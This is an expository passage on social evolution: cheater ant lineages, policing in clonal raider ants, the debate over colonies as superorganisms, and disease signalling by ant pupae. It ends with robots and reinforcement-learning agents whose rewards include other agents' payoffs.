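The team concluded that these ants formed a distinct cheater lineage. Mitochondrial DNA also showed that the local small ants were more closely related to the large ants than to small ants from another population. The cheaters had therefore descended from cooperative ants of the same species. Some other genotypes can produce both large and small ants, presumably depending on how much food the larvae get, so body size alone does not identify a cheater.

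Dobata and Tsuji (2013), in *Public goods dilemma in asexual ant societies*, found that when cheaters and workers lived together in laboratory groups, the cheaters survived better and produced more offspring than the workers did. Groups made up only of cheaters produced no offspring. Ryukyu Shimpo's *Researchers find that ants that do not work live longer* (2013) adds that the workers had to do the cheaters' share of the work and died sooner as a result. The cheaters' offspring did not work either.

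A calculation with invented figures shows how cheaters can spread while destroying their colony. Suppose the colony starts with 90 workers and 10 cheaters. Each worker does enough work to raise two young, and cheaters do no work. A cheater lays three times as many eggs as a worker, and all adults die after one generation.

| Generation | Workers | Cheaters | Cheaters' share of the colony |
|---|---|---|---|
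| Start | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 135 | 45 | 25% |
| 2 | 135 | 135 | 50% |
| 3 | 68 | 203 | 75% |
| 4 | 14 | 122 | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 26 | 96% |

A colony that started with 100 workers and no cheaters would have 3,200 ants after five generations. In the mixed colony, the cheaters' share rises every generation, but the colony stops growing from the third generation and then collapses. Selection favours cheaters within a colony, but it also favours colonies that have no cheaters over those that do. This fits field observations that the more large ants a colony contains, the fewer offspring their nestmates produce.

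The cheater lineage has nonetheless lasted an estimated 200 to 9,200 generations, according to *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'*. Even 200 generations is far longer than a lineage confined to one declining colony could survive. The same cheater genotype appeared in several colonies whose other members had different genotypes, so cheaters must sometimes move between nests.

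### How closely the ants resemble a transmissible cancer

Dobata and Tsuji compare the cheaters with cancer cells, which also descend from cooperative ancestors and multiply by exploiting cooperators. Most cancers die with the body they arose in, but a few can pass between animals. One spreads among dogs, mainly by mating, and another spreads among Tasmanian devils through bites. The tumour cells in these cancers descend from a different animal than the one they are growing in. The *Pristomyrmex* cheaters and the Cape bee lineage resemble them in this respect, and *Cancer*, an ecological account of tumours, describes both as "social cancers".

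The comparison also suggests how colonies might keep cheaters out. An immune system recognises foreign cells by the molecules on their surfaces, and ants recognise foreign ants largely by the waxy hydrocarbons on their bodies. The dog tumour reduces the surface molecules that would identify it as foreign, while Dobata and Tsuji attribute the devil tumour's success to low diversity in these molecules among devils. *Pristomyrmex* colonies usually reject strangers, so the cheaters must also have some way to avoid rejection, but nobody has established how they do it.

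The analogy between *Pristomyrmex* cheaters and a transmissible cancer has limits. A healthy body consists of one clone, whereas *Pristomyrmex* colonies often contain several genotypes even without cheaters. *Colony Fusion in a Parthenogenetic Ant, Pristomyrmex punctatus* describes colonies that merge and then contain unrelated workers. In such a nest, the cheaters are the most harmful of several competing lineages rather than the only foreign one. The devil tumour has severely reduced its host population within a few decades, but cheaters and cooperative ants coexisted in the Japanese population for at least 25 years. The analogy probably better fits the Cape lineage, which kills its hosts quickly and has spread over a large area.

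### Executions in the clonal raider ant

Colonies of the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, come much closer to being groups of copies. They have no queens, and all the workers can lay eggs by thelytoky. Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013), in *Non-nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant*, found that colonies on Okinawa never contained more than one asexual lineage and average relatedness within a colony was 0.99. These ants still kill each other, although by the calculation above, ants this similar should hardly ever have conflicting interests.

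The colony works in a cycle. For about 18 days the ants stay in the nest and lay eggs together. Then the eggs hatch, and for about 16 days the adults stop laying and raid other ants' nests for brood to feed to the larvae. When the larvae pupate, the adults begin to lay again.

Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013), in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, watched 11 laboratory colonies of roughly 500 to 5,000 ants for 13 months. Occasionally, several workers dragged a nestmate out of the nest, held her down by her legs, and bit and stung her for hours or days. She often died. The team dissected 201 victims and found that 92.5% had four to six ovarioles. Ants with that many make up only about 5% of a normal colony. Of 198 attackers, 93.4% had two ovarioles.

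The timing of the attacks suggests that the victims were attacked because they had failed to stop laying. Of 167 attacks whose timing the team recorded, about 85% took place in the foraging phase, when no ant should have been laying. The victims' ovaries were as well developed as those of ants in the laying phase, while other ants of the same type had inactive ovaries at that time. Most victims were about a month old, so they had just been through their first laying phase.

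To find out what normally stops the ants from reproducing, Teseo and colleagues set up 16 experimental colonies, half of them without larvae. On the third day they moved larvae from four of the colonies that had them to four that did not, and over eight days they dissected 1,335 ants. Ants without larvae activated their ovaries, and the presence of larvae suppressed ovary activity. *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect* (2026) identifies a volatile compound, made only by larvae, as a likely signal that inhibits egg-laying in adults. The compound probably acts by lowering an insulin-like hormone, since artificially raising that hormone makes adults reproduce even when larvae are present.

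The victims could still have been a hidden cheater lineage like the one in *Pristomyrmex*. The team therefore compared the genes of victims, attackers and ants that had not been attacked. In eight colonies, all three groups were identical at every marker tested. Two other colonies each contained two genotypes that differed at one marker, but neither genotype was more common among the victims. A cheater lineage would also be expected to lay more than its share of eggs in the laying phase, when they would be hard to notice, rather than in the phase when laying is conspicuous.

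A handful of markers cannot rule out a mutation elsewhere in the genome. But the team estimated that between 0.09% and 0.9% of all ants are attacked, probably too many for new mutations to explain. They think most victims differ in how their genes are switched on or off, so their ovaries do not respond normally to the larvae.

### A rival or a malfunction

Since the attackers are as closely related to the victim's young as to anyone else's, they can gain only if the colony as a whole does better without her. Teseo and colleagues argue that ants laying out of phase would keep larvae in the nest at all times, so the colony could no longer alternate between laying and raiding. Oldroyd (2013), in *Social Evolution*, likewise takes the case as evidence that colony economics plays a role in policing, separate from genetic conflict.

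The efficiency explanation is better supported here than in wasps with once-mated queens, where relatedness and selfish egg-eating make the evidence harder to interpret. The size of the benefit is unknown. Ants without larvae can lay within five to nine days, so a colony without a cycle might lay more eggs than a normal one. Teseo and colleagues infer that the cycle must have advantages that outweigh this, because colonies without one have not taken over, but they did not compare the output of colonies with and without policing. They also accept that policing may have begun in a sexual ancestor as a way to suppress genuine rivals.

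Policing a rival and correcting a malfunction can look the same, since in both cases workers attack a nestmate with active ovaries. They differ in whether the attack also serves the victim's interests. A honey bee worker loses inclusive fitness when others eat her egg. A raider ant whose laying harms the colony is a clone of the ants that kill her, so if her death lets the colony raise more young, it increases her inclusive fitness too.

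Teseo and colleagues compare the executions to an immune system destroying cancer cells, and call both the executed ants and the cancer cells selfish. The term fits most of the ants poorly, because an ant whose ovaries fail to respond to larvae is not promoting genes that differ from her nestmates' unless a mutation caused the failure. Kronauer describes the mechanism more exactly in Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows*, as one that eliminates individuals that do not respond properly to normal social cues.

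A follow-up experiment supports the idea of a malfunction. *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013) reports that residents never attacked fertile ants placed in colonies that were in the foraging phase, so active ovaries alone are not enough to provoke a killing. This makes sense if the introduced ants could still respond to larvae, because their ovaries would soon have shut down and killing them would have wasted useful workers. Victims in the first study had an unusual mixture of hydrocarbons on their bodies, which differed even from that of normal egg-layers. Workers may recognise victims by this mixture, but nobody has shown that it triggers the attacks.

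The distinction also affects what should happen over many generations. If a rival's genes help her avoid policing, her descendants inherit them, and selection makes the lineage harder to detect, as with the Cape lineage's queen-like pheromones. An ant that malfunctions because of a developmental accident has no such advantage to pass on. Colonies that recognise these ants more accurately should do better, and no opposing lineage evolves to evade detection.

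### Clones that change or meet other clones

A lineage that reproduces without mating can produce its own parasites if a malfunction is heritable. *Illuminating the evolution of social parasite ants* (2023) describes mutant raider ants that look like miniature queens, with stubs of wings. Eggs from this strain develop into queen-like ants even when normal ants raise them, so the difference is inherited. The mutants depend on normal workers to survive, as do the queens of parasitic ant species that have no workers of their own. The strain appears to have arisen when an ant ended up with two copies of a stretch of chromosome that her mother had only one copy of. The same imperfection in thelytoky makes Cape workers near-copies instead of exact copies.

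Researchers have also mistaken genetically mixed colonies for clones. Early studies of *Platythyrea punctata*, another ant that reproduces by thelytoky, seemed to show policing without genetic conflict. Teseo and colleagues point out that later work found many mixed colonies, formed when colonies fuse, and more policing in the more mixed ones. Some of that policing may therefore have been directed at rivals. This is why the genetic tests on the attacked raider ants are important.

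Raider ant colonies stay uniform partly because their workers reject foreigners, especially those from unrelated lineages. A colony can also defend itself by removing the eggs of outsiders that get in. In *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers*, Holland, Zanette and colleagues tested this defence in the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, whose workers sometimes enter other colonies and lay eggs there. Between 1% and 3% of the workers in wild colonies were born in a different one. The team placed 744 worker-laid eggs in 119 artificial wax cells across ten colonies. Some came from the colony's own workers, which the team had kept apart so that they would lay, and the others came from workers of a different colony.

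Early in the season, before a colony's own workers normally begin to lay, 15% of the foreign eggs remained after 20 hours, compared with 24% of the home workers' eggs. The difference was modest, and the bees removed most of both kinds. Later in the season there was no such difference. Holland and colleagues had expected policing to be weaker early on and less effective against foreign eggs. One reason for the opposite result may be that a worker-laid egg found early in the season normally comes from an outsider, so a colony that kept it would raise an unrelated male.

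## When a colony counts as a single organism

A *superorganism* is an insect colony regarded as an individual. Comparing the raider ants' executions with an immune system treats the colony this way. But biologists disagree about what qualifies a colony as a superorganism, and the same colony can meet some of their criteria and fail others.

### How biologists came to use the term

The ant specialist William Morton Wheeler published "The ant-colony as an organism" in 1911. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) describes why he thought a colony was an individual. It acts as a unit, keeps its identity over time, and develops, whereas a crowd of solitary insects only gathers. Most importantly, the workers of some species leave reproduction to others, so the unit that reproduces is the whole colony. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* (Sgolastra, 2025)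 quotes a passage in which Wheeler likened the queen to the egg from which a body develops, and the castes to its tissues. *Revising the Superorganism* traces the word "superorganism" to Wheeler's works of 1920 and 1928, though other authors date it to 1911.

By the middle of the century the term had become mainly an analogy. Alfred Emerson thought that comparing colonies with bodies could help researchers find the mechanisms that hold a colony together. Use of the term declined sharply after the 1960s, as biologists came to prefer explanations based on selection between genes. They could explain sterile workers by kin selection without treating the colony as an individual, and in 1966 G. C. Williams criticised the idea that groups have adaptations of their own.

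David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived the term in 1989 with a new definition, in which an organism is something to which natural selection has given a functional organisation. A colony therefore qualifies if selection between colonies is stronger than selection within them. Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson took a similar view in their 2009 book *The Superorganism*. They also argued that a colony has no central command and must therefore organise itself, which drew attention away from the physiological side of Wheeler's comparison.

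### Four criteria applied to two bees

Biologists have since used several criteria, four of which give different results. The honey bee and the stingless bee *Melipona favosa* illustrate this, because honey bee workers produce almost none of their colony's males, while *M. favosa* workers produce nearly all of theirs.

| Criterion | Honey bee | *Melipona favosa* |
|---|---|---|
| High cooperation and little actual conflict | Strong case | Weaker case: about 8% of females become queens, most of them surplus |
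| Irreversible castes | Met | Met |
| Colony-level control of how members develop | Strong case | Doubtful: larvae determine their own caste |
| No selection within the colony | Narrowly missed: about one male in 1,000 is a worker's son | Clearly missed: about 95% of males are workers' sons |

Strassmann and Queller describe an organism as a unit in which almost every part contributes to the survival and reproduction of the whole, and few parts gain at the expense of others. A flock of birds is not an organism, because its members compete for food and hide behind each other from predators. An insect colony is much closer to one, even though its members move separately and differ genetically. In 2009 Queller and Strassmann developed this idea by treating being an organism as a matter of degree. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* summarises their account as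 saying that a unit is more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict, and that the parts need not inherit their genes in the same way.

Honey bee colonies do well by this criterion, but some violent conflict remains. When a colony divides, the workers rear several new queens, many of them half sisters. The old queen leaves with much of the workforce, and the first new queen to emerge stings her rivals to death in their cells. The killing involves only a few individuals, because workers limit how many larvae become queens.

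It can be hard to tell how much of a colony's behaviour is cooperation. Stingless bee workers, for example, regurgitate food into a brood cell one after another before the queen lays there. Strassmann and Queller suspect that this apparently coordinated routine is partly a contest over who gets to lay. Far more workers attend than the task requires, and the queen is often aggressive towards them. A worker seals the cell with her abdomen inside it, which puts her in a position to lay an egg herself. The routine also differs considerably between species, which would be odd for an efficient means of communication but is common in evolutionary arms races.

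*Contextual organismality* (2016) criticises ratings of this kind for treating a group as if it never changed. In Saxon wasp colonies, for example, workers' sons are rare in young nests and common in older ones, so the colony would be more of an organism early in the season than late.

**Irreversible castes.** Jacobus Boomsma and Richard Gawne argued in 2018 that later definitions of a superorganism were less precise than Wheeler's. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) relates this argument to obligate eusociality, in which individuals commit irreversibly to a caste early in development, so that workers cannot leave to found colonies. The workers need not be completely sterile, so both bees qualify, even though *M. favosa* workers lay most of the male eggs.

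This criterion is easier to apply than a scale of cooperation, and it helps explain why colonies last, because workers that cannot live alone depend on the queen and she depends on them. But the castes of some species are less fixed than they appear. In one ant species described as a superorganism, workers have mated and founded colonies. Cape honey bee workers can produce daughters without mating. A worker's reproductive role may therefore change even when her body cannot.

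Bourke discusses a broader theory from Boomsma, who argued in 2022 that a lineage becomes superorganismal when its workers commit irreversibly to helping, and that anything that evolves later, including policing, is an elaboration. In his account, conflict in such a colony affects how the colony divides resources, for example between males and young queens, but not how it acquires them.

Bourke doubts that dividing resources and acquiring them are so separate. A *Melipona* larva that becomes a surplus queen leaves the colony with one fewer worker to gather food. In other species, workers that may later lay eggs do less work, and some leave to lay in other colonies. Bourke also asks why complete worker sterility seems to appear late in social evolution if whole generations of workers became committed helpers at once. He prefers to think of individuality as building up. Resolving conflict lets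 colonies grow larger and more productive, and in a larger colony each worker is less likely to replace the queen, which reduces conflict further.

**Functional organisation.** Canciani and colleagues think a colony has a form of individuality if its organisation controls how its members develop. Most researchers explain order in colonies by *self-organisation*, in which members follow simple rules in responding to each other and a pattern emerges without anything directing it. Robots can also self-organise. In one experiment, they followed a few rules for picking up and dropping frisbees and gathered one of two kinds into a cluster, much as some ants sort their brood.

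Canciani and colleagues argue that honey bee colonies also have a higher level of control. A worker typically nurses the brood until she is about 11 days old, does other jobs in the nest until about day 18, and then forages. Rising levels of a hormone drive these changes. Foragers pass younger bees a chemical that delays their development, so fewer become foragers when there are already plenty. This is ordinary self-organisation, because the number of foragers regulates itself. But the queen and the older larvae also give off chemicals that delay development, while a chemical from young larvae speeds it up. Canciani and colleagues classify these signals as a higher level of control because they come from outside the workforce they regulate.

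Such control could be useful after a colony divides. The swarm that leaves gets no new workers for at least three weeks, so its bees are older than nurses usually are. Some foragers return to nursing, and their glands that produce larval food grow again. Canciani and colleagues suggest that the chemicals from the queen and brood cause this change.

The distinction between self-organisation and higher-level control is not very sharp. The number of larvae depends on how many nurses the colony had earlier, so the brood's chemicals are also part of a feedback loop, but a slower one. The contrast between common wasps and honey bees is clearer evidence that species differ in organisation. When a common wasp queen dies, her workers start laying, almost stop foraging and turn to cannibalism. Honey bees that lose their queen keep foraging, enlarge the cells of suitable larvae and feed those larvae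 royal jelly to produce a replacement.

Honey bee adults control which caste a larva enters, but *Melipona* adults do not, so a *Melipona* colony lacks an important part of the control that Canciani and colleagues emphasise. Their account also leaves out whose genes benefit. A colony could regulate its workforce precisely and still have a serious conflict over who lays the eggs.

**No selection within the colony.** Gardner and Grafen set the strictest condition in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009). They distinguish selection between groups from adaptation by groups. A group has adaptations of its own only if natural selection works as though the group were trying to maximise its own fitness. According to *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, they found that this holds for clonal groups and, to a lesser extent, for groups in which something represses competition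 between members. A colony may therefore still not meet their condition even if selection between colonies is far stronger than selection within them, which would satisfy Wilson and Sober.

Policing cannot be an adaptation of the group. It evolves because members compete to reproduce, and a group counts as a single organism only once that competition has ended. Honey bee policing can bring a colony very close to ending that competition, but it is an adaptation of the workers.

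Gardner and Grafen assumed that all members of a group are interchangeable. That assumption suits a colony of clonal ants but not the colonies Wheeler had in mind, where queens reproduce and workers do not. Twyman and Gardner extended the theory to cover those colonies.

### The colony as a maximising agent

Twyman and Gardner model a large population of colonies, each with one queen and the same number of workers. Only the queens reproduce. Each individual has a genetic value *p*, which sums up the effects of its genes on some trait. In the simplest case, *p* is 1 for an individual that carries a gene variant and 0 for one that does not. To calculate a colony's genetic value, they weight each member's value by what that member contributes to future generations. Workers contribute nothing directly, so the colony's value is the queen's.

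The model then uses an equation that George Price published in 1970. If *w* is a colony's expected number of offspring divided by the population average, natural selection changes the average genetic value by

Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *p*)

The covariance is the average of *w* × *p* minus the average of *w* times the average of *p*. It is positive if colonies with higher genetic values tend to have more offspring. Suppose the queens of two out of four colonies carry a variant, and those two colonies have a relative fitness of 1.2 while the other two have 0.8. The average of *w* × *p* is 0.6, and the average of *w* times the average of *p* is 0.5, so selection raises the variant's frequency by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Price's full equation has another term for changes in transmission from parent to offspring, which Twyman and Gardner leave out because they are interested only in selection.

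The other half of the theory is an *optimisation program*, a mathematical description of an agent with a goal. It consists of the strategies available to the agent and a function that scores how well each achieves the goal. Here the agent is the colony and its strategy is its phenotype, π, meaning all of its form, physiology and behaviour. The score is the colony's expected reproductive success, *W*(π). A colony is optimal if no available phenotype would give a higher *W*(π). The goal is a metaphor, like an insect's interest, and selection may never reach the optimum.

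To justify the metaphor, Twyman and Gardner look for six correspondences between the optimisation program and natural selection.

| | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | All colonies are optimal | Selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency |
| II | All colonies are optimal | No rare variant can spread |
| III | All colonies are equally far from optimal | Selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency |
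| IV | All colonies are equally far from optimal | At least one variant would spread if it appeared |
| V | Colonies differ in how close they are to optimal | Each gene's expected change is its covariance with colony fitness |
| VI | Selection is not expected to change any gene's frequency, and no rare variant can spread | All colonies are optimal |

Correspondences I and III hold because colonies that all have the same fitness have a covariance of zero between fitness and anything else. For II and IV, suppose a fraction *v* of the colonies have a new variant. If their relative fitness is *w*<sub>V</sub> and that of the others is *w*<sub>R</sub>, selection changes the variant's frequency by

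*v*(1 − *v*)(*w*<sub>V</sub> − *w*<sub>R</sub>)

If the other colonies are optimal, *w*<sub>V</sub> cannot exceed *w*<sub>R</sub>, so the variant cannot spread. If they are all equally far from optimal, some better phenotype exists, and a variant that produces it will spread. Correspondence V is Price's equation with *W*(π), scaled by the population average, in place of *w*. Correspondence VI follows from IV and V. If no gene frequency is expected to change, the colonies must all do equally well, and if no variant can spread either, they must all be optimal.

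### Why a little relatedness is enough

Twyman and Gardner tested the correspondences under three assumptions about whose genes determine the colony's phenotype. If only the queen's genes determine it, all six correspondences hold regardless of relatedness. The workers are then just an extension of the queen, like a nest or a web. They include this case to explore the logic and do not consider it realistic.

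Workers' genes certainly affect how a real colony behaves, but workers in the model cannot pass those genes on. If workers control the phenotype, the change due to selection is

variance in *p* among queens × relatedness of workers to the queen × effect of workers' genes on colony fitness

In the four-colony example, the variance is 0.25. If the effect of workers' genes is 0.4, a relatedness of 1/2 gives a change of 0.05, from 50% to 55%. A relatedness of 0.01 gives a change of only 0.001, though still in the same direction.

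When workers cannot reproduce, any positive relatedness is enough for selection to improve the colony, although it works more slowly when relatedness is low. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, which requires relatedness (*r*) times benefit (*b*) to exceed the cost to the worker's own reproduction. A worker that cannot reproduce has no offspring to lose, so her cost is zero, and *rb* exceeds zero whenever *r* and *b* are positive.

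If relatedness is zero, correspondence V holds only trivially, because the predicted change is always zero. Ants that have killed their mother and are raising a parasitic queen's young are in this situation. A gene that made them better nurses would help the parasite, but the parasite's offspring would not carry it. All six correspondences also hold if the queen and workers share control, but here too selection can act on the workers' contribution only if they are related to the queen.

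Twyman and Gardner use this result to explain how queens in obligately eusocial species could later evolve to mate with several males, even though such species seem to have arisen only in lineages whose queens mated once. After workers could no longer reproduce, relatedness no longer needed to stay high, and extra mates could bring advantages such as more sperm and a larger workforce. However, the model has no males. In real colonies, extra mates reduce relatedness among the workers but not between the queen and her daughters, which is always 1/2. The argument would be stronger if the model included the fathers' genes.

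The result also depends on how new variants appear. Gardner and Grafen introduced them as rare individuals, which might not end up in the same group. An improvement that needed several carriers might therefore never occur, so IV and VI failed for groups with repressed competition. Twyman and Gardner introduced whole colonies that already had the improved phenotype, for example by migration. This makes it easier to show that selection favours a better colony, but it leaves out how the improvement first arises.

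### Why the correspondences fail when workers reproduce

If workers lay eggs, a gene can become more common within a colony without any change in how many young the colony produces. Colony fitness measures only selection between colonies, so it no longer predicts the overall effect of selection. Twyman and Gardner conclude that all six correspondences fail in that case.

Suppose every colony produces as many young as possible, and a variant appears that makes workers replace some of the queen's sons with their own without reducing the colony's output. The variant spreads even though all colonies do equally well. I and II therefore fail, because selection can continue when every colony is optimal. III fails because selection can also continue when all colonies perform equally poorly. V fails because the covariance leaves out the gains within colonies. IV can fail too, because a variant that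 makes a colony more productive may become less common within it.

VI fails because selection can reach equilibrium while colonies are still producing less than they could. In the model of worker laying described earlier, 14% of workers lay at equilibrium when the queen has mated once and there is no policing. The colony would raise more young if all workers worked instead of laying, but a variant that made workers stop laying would not spread.

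The same problem arises when several queens share a nest, as they do in many ant species. One queen's genes can spread because she lays a larger share of the eggs, even if the nest produces no more young. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge that complete monopoly by a single queen is rare, and that researchers have described it only in some stingless bees and some ants.

Taken strictly, their result excludes the honey bee, the best-known candidate for a superorganism. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the correspondences break down, which the proofs do not address. Since only one honey bee male in 1,000 is a worker's son, colony fitness probably still predicts most of how selection affects traits such as foraging. It would be a poor guide to egg-laying and policing, because policing is worthwhile only if workers try to reproduce. In *M. favosa*, where workers produce most of the males,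 it would be unreliable for more traits.

Even complete monopoly would not remove every conflict. The model does not include sex differences, so it leaves out the dispute between queens and workers over how much to invest in males. Twyman and Gardner note that this dispute could still make colonies perform poorly.

### Ant pupae that signal for their own destruction

Colonies have several collective defences that resemble those of a body. Honey bees heat the nest to fight heat-sensitive pathogens, and some sick insects leave the colony. A colony can lose workers as long as it continues to reproduce. Sgolastra compares this to a body, which can lose cells as long as its reproductive cells survive. Canciani and colleagues point out that large colonies, like large animals, use less energy per gram than small ones.

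One of the closest parallels between a colony and a single organism comes from the invasive garden ant, *Lasius neglectus*. When a fungus infects a pupa, workers pull it from its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it. This kills the pupa before the fungus becomes infectious. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* found that infected pupae carry more of certain waxy compounds on their surface. These compounds hardly evaporate, so workers have to be very close to detect them, which may help them pick out the infected pupa from a pile.

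Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, tested whether the pupae were actively signalling or the compounds were just a by-product of illness. They infected some pupae and gave others a sham treatment, then kept each one either alone or with two workers. A by-product should appear in every infected pupa, but a signal that burdens the pupa is worth making only if workers are there to receive it.

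Ants rub their surface compounds onto each other, so the team had to separate what a pupa made from what it picked up from workers. They fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, which marked the workers' own compounds. Among 323 worker pupae, two compounds increased only in those that were both infected and accompanied by workers. Immune genes became more active in all infected pupae, with or without workers, so the immune response alone could not explain the increase.

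The team then coated healthy pupae with extracts from signalling or non-signalling pupae. Workers unpacked more of the pupae coated with extracts from signalling ones. This supports the view that the chemicals cause the behaviour, although the result for worker pupae was only just significant (*p* = 0.0496 in a one-sided test). A single related compound that makes honey bees remove diseased brood had no effect on the ants, so they probably respond to a different compound or a mixture.

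Infected queen pupae did not signal. Dawson and colleagues found that they fought the infection better than worker pupae did. Queen pupae received roughly ten times the dose, yet the amount of fungus in them peaked and then fell almost threefold, while in worker pupae it kept rising. The team concluded that pupae signal when they are losing to the infection, not merely because they have one. The queen pupae's failure to signal is therefore not necessarily selfish, even though a young queen has more to lose than a worker. No queen pupa in the experiment seems to have been losing to the infection, so it remains unknown whether a dying queen would signal.

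Dawson and colleagues compare the signal to the way infected cells in a body alert the immune cells that destroy them. A worker pupa that is likely to die anyway loses little by signalling, and its relatives benefit if the fungus doesn't spread. The signal is therefore good evidence that selection can produce defences among separate insects that resemble those within a body, but it doesn't show that the colony is free of conflict.

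The ants also came from supercolonies, large populations whose nests contain many queens, so they don't meet Twyman and Gardner's single-queen condition. Strassmann and Queller note that species that form supercolonies descend from ancestors whose colony members were more closely related. The signal may have evolved in those ancestors, or the benefits of controlling disease may be large enough to favour it even at lower relatedness.

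Colonies and bodies also differ in how they specialise. Strassmann and Queller report that social insects almost never have as many as five physical castes, whereas many small multicellular organisms have ten or more cell types. An insect can walk to wherever the colony needs it and do several jobs, so colonies may need fewer specialised types than bodies do.

Conflict may also explain a weakness that a well-designed body would avoid. A leafcutter ant colony can have millions of workers but only one queen, and the colony dies when she does. A spare queen would protect it, but Strassmann and Queller suggest that the harm from rivalry between the queens would outweigh that benefit.

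### Conflict inside bodies

If an organism had to be completely free of internal conflict, most animals would not qualify either. Cancer is an example of such conflict. Bourke explains that the mutations driving a tumour's growth are not in the body's eggs or sperm. The tumour's genes therefore benefit from growth that harms the body, even if the benefit ends when the body dies.

Other conflicts involve genes that a body carries from the start. *Transposons* are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. They can make up much of the genome, use resources and interfere with how the body works. *Meiotic drive* genes get into more than the expected half of the eggs or sperm. *Multicellularity in animals* (2022) adds that genes conflict if they pass to the next generation by different routes. For example, the genes in mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, usually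 come only from the mother, so they gain nothing from her sons, while the genes in the cell's nucleus gain from offspring of both sexes.

Bodies limit these conflicts in ways similar to colonies. Many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development. Hudson Reeve and Robert Jeanne proposed that this evolved because a cell line with fewer mutations is, on average, more closely related to the body's other cell lines than they are to one another, so the other cells do best by supporting it. Bourke sees a parallel in large insect colonies, where a worker is more closely related to the queen's young than she would be to another worker's, and so does best by helping the queen.

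These examples favour treating being an organism as a matter of degree, as Strassmann and Queller do, because the strictest criterion would exclude bodies as well as honey bee colonies. But conflict can go further in a colony, whose members usually differ genetically from the start. Bourke points out that nothing in a body corresponds to workers killing their queen, since a body's other cells would gain nothing by destroying its reproductive cells early.

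He also warns against judging the importance of conflict from living species alone. Lineages whose internal conflicts became overwhelming would have died out, so we can study only the bodies and colonies that kept conflict under control.

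## Robots and learning agents rewarded for each other's success

Biologists can seldom measure exactly how much an act of helping harms the helper or benefits the recipient. Researchers who work with artificial agents can set both amounts, and they can watch groups fail as well as succeed. They can also choose how much stake the agents have in one another, either by letting them evolve in groups of relatives or by counting each agent's success in the others' rewards. The second method gives a definite value to the agents' *objective overlap*, the weight an agent's objective gives to another agent's success, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own).

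### Robots that evolved to share food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small robots that foraged for eight food items in an arena 50 centimetres across. A robot that pushed an item to a white wall either kept the reward, which earned it *c* points, or shared it, which earned it nothing and gave the other seven robots *b* points to divide equally.

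A simple neural network controlled each robot, turning readings from six sensors into a speed for each wheel and a decision about sharing. The robot's 33 genes, initially random, set the strengths of the network's 33 connections. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its points, which came from the items it had kept and its portion of the items others had shared. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. This would be impractical with real robots, but the team had previously found that evolved genomes produced similar behaviour in real robots and in simulations.

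Relatedness mattered only because it determined who received a robot's help, since the scoring did not reward helping relatives. For a relatedness of 0.75, the team grouped seven clones of one robot with one unrelated robot. A robot picked at random from this group has a 7/8 chance of being one of the clones, in which case six of its seven companions are copies of it. On average, 7/8 × 6/7, or three-quarters, of the benefit of sharing therefore goes to copies of the sharer. Other mixtures gave a relatedness of about 0.5 and 0.25, and the team also tested groups made up entirely of clones and groups of unrelated robots.

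The team paired each of these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations for each pair. Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, predicts that sharing will spread when relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*, and it did in every case. When relatedness was below *c*/*b*, sharing became rare. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of 50% on average, but the populations drifted far apart, as expected if neither choice has an advantage.

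The rule's original derivation assumes that genes have small effects and do not interact, but neither was true of the robots' genes. In over 40% of tests, a single mutation of moderate size changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. In nearly 60%, the effect of a mutation depended on another gene. The rule predicted the results anyway, which is strong evidence that it can hold despite complicated genetics. The derivation also assumes that the value of help does not depend on what others do. This was true of the shared items in the experiment, so it did not test tasks in which one robot's help is useful only if another helps too.

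*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* compared the two extremes of relatedness in another task. In all ten simulations, robots paired with clones evolved to help a lot, while robots with unrelated partners evolved to help very little. The unrelated robots helped less than they would have by accident if they had been unable to see their partners, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

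### Counting another agent's payoff in the reward

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, used agents that learn instead of evolving. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring it a higher numerical reward. Rosseau and colleagues gave each agent a "genotype", a string of numbers whose only effect is to determine how much other agents' payoffs count in that agent's reward.

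The similarity between two agents, *h*, is the share of positions at which their strings match. The strings 1111 and 1110 match at three positions out of four, so *h* is 3/4. An agent's reward from an encounter is then

own payoff + *h* × the other agent's payoff

The agents play the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player either cooperates, giving up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*, or defects by refusing. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the results are as follows.

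| Agent's choice | Other's choice | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Reward if *h* = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Both therefore defect and get 0, when cooperating would have given them 2 each. If each agent's reward also includes three-quarters of the other's payoff, it gains 1.25 by cooperating, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither agent would do better by changing its own choice alone.

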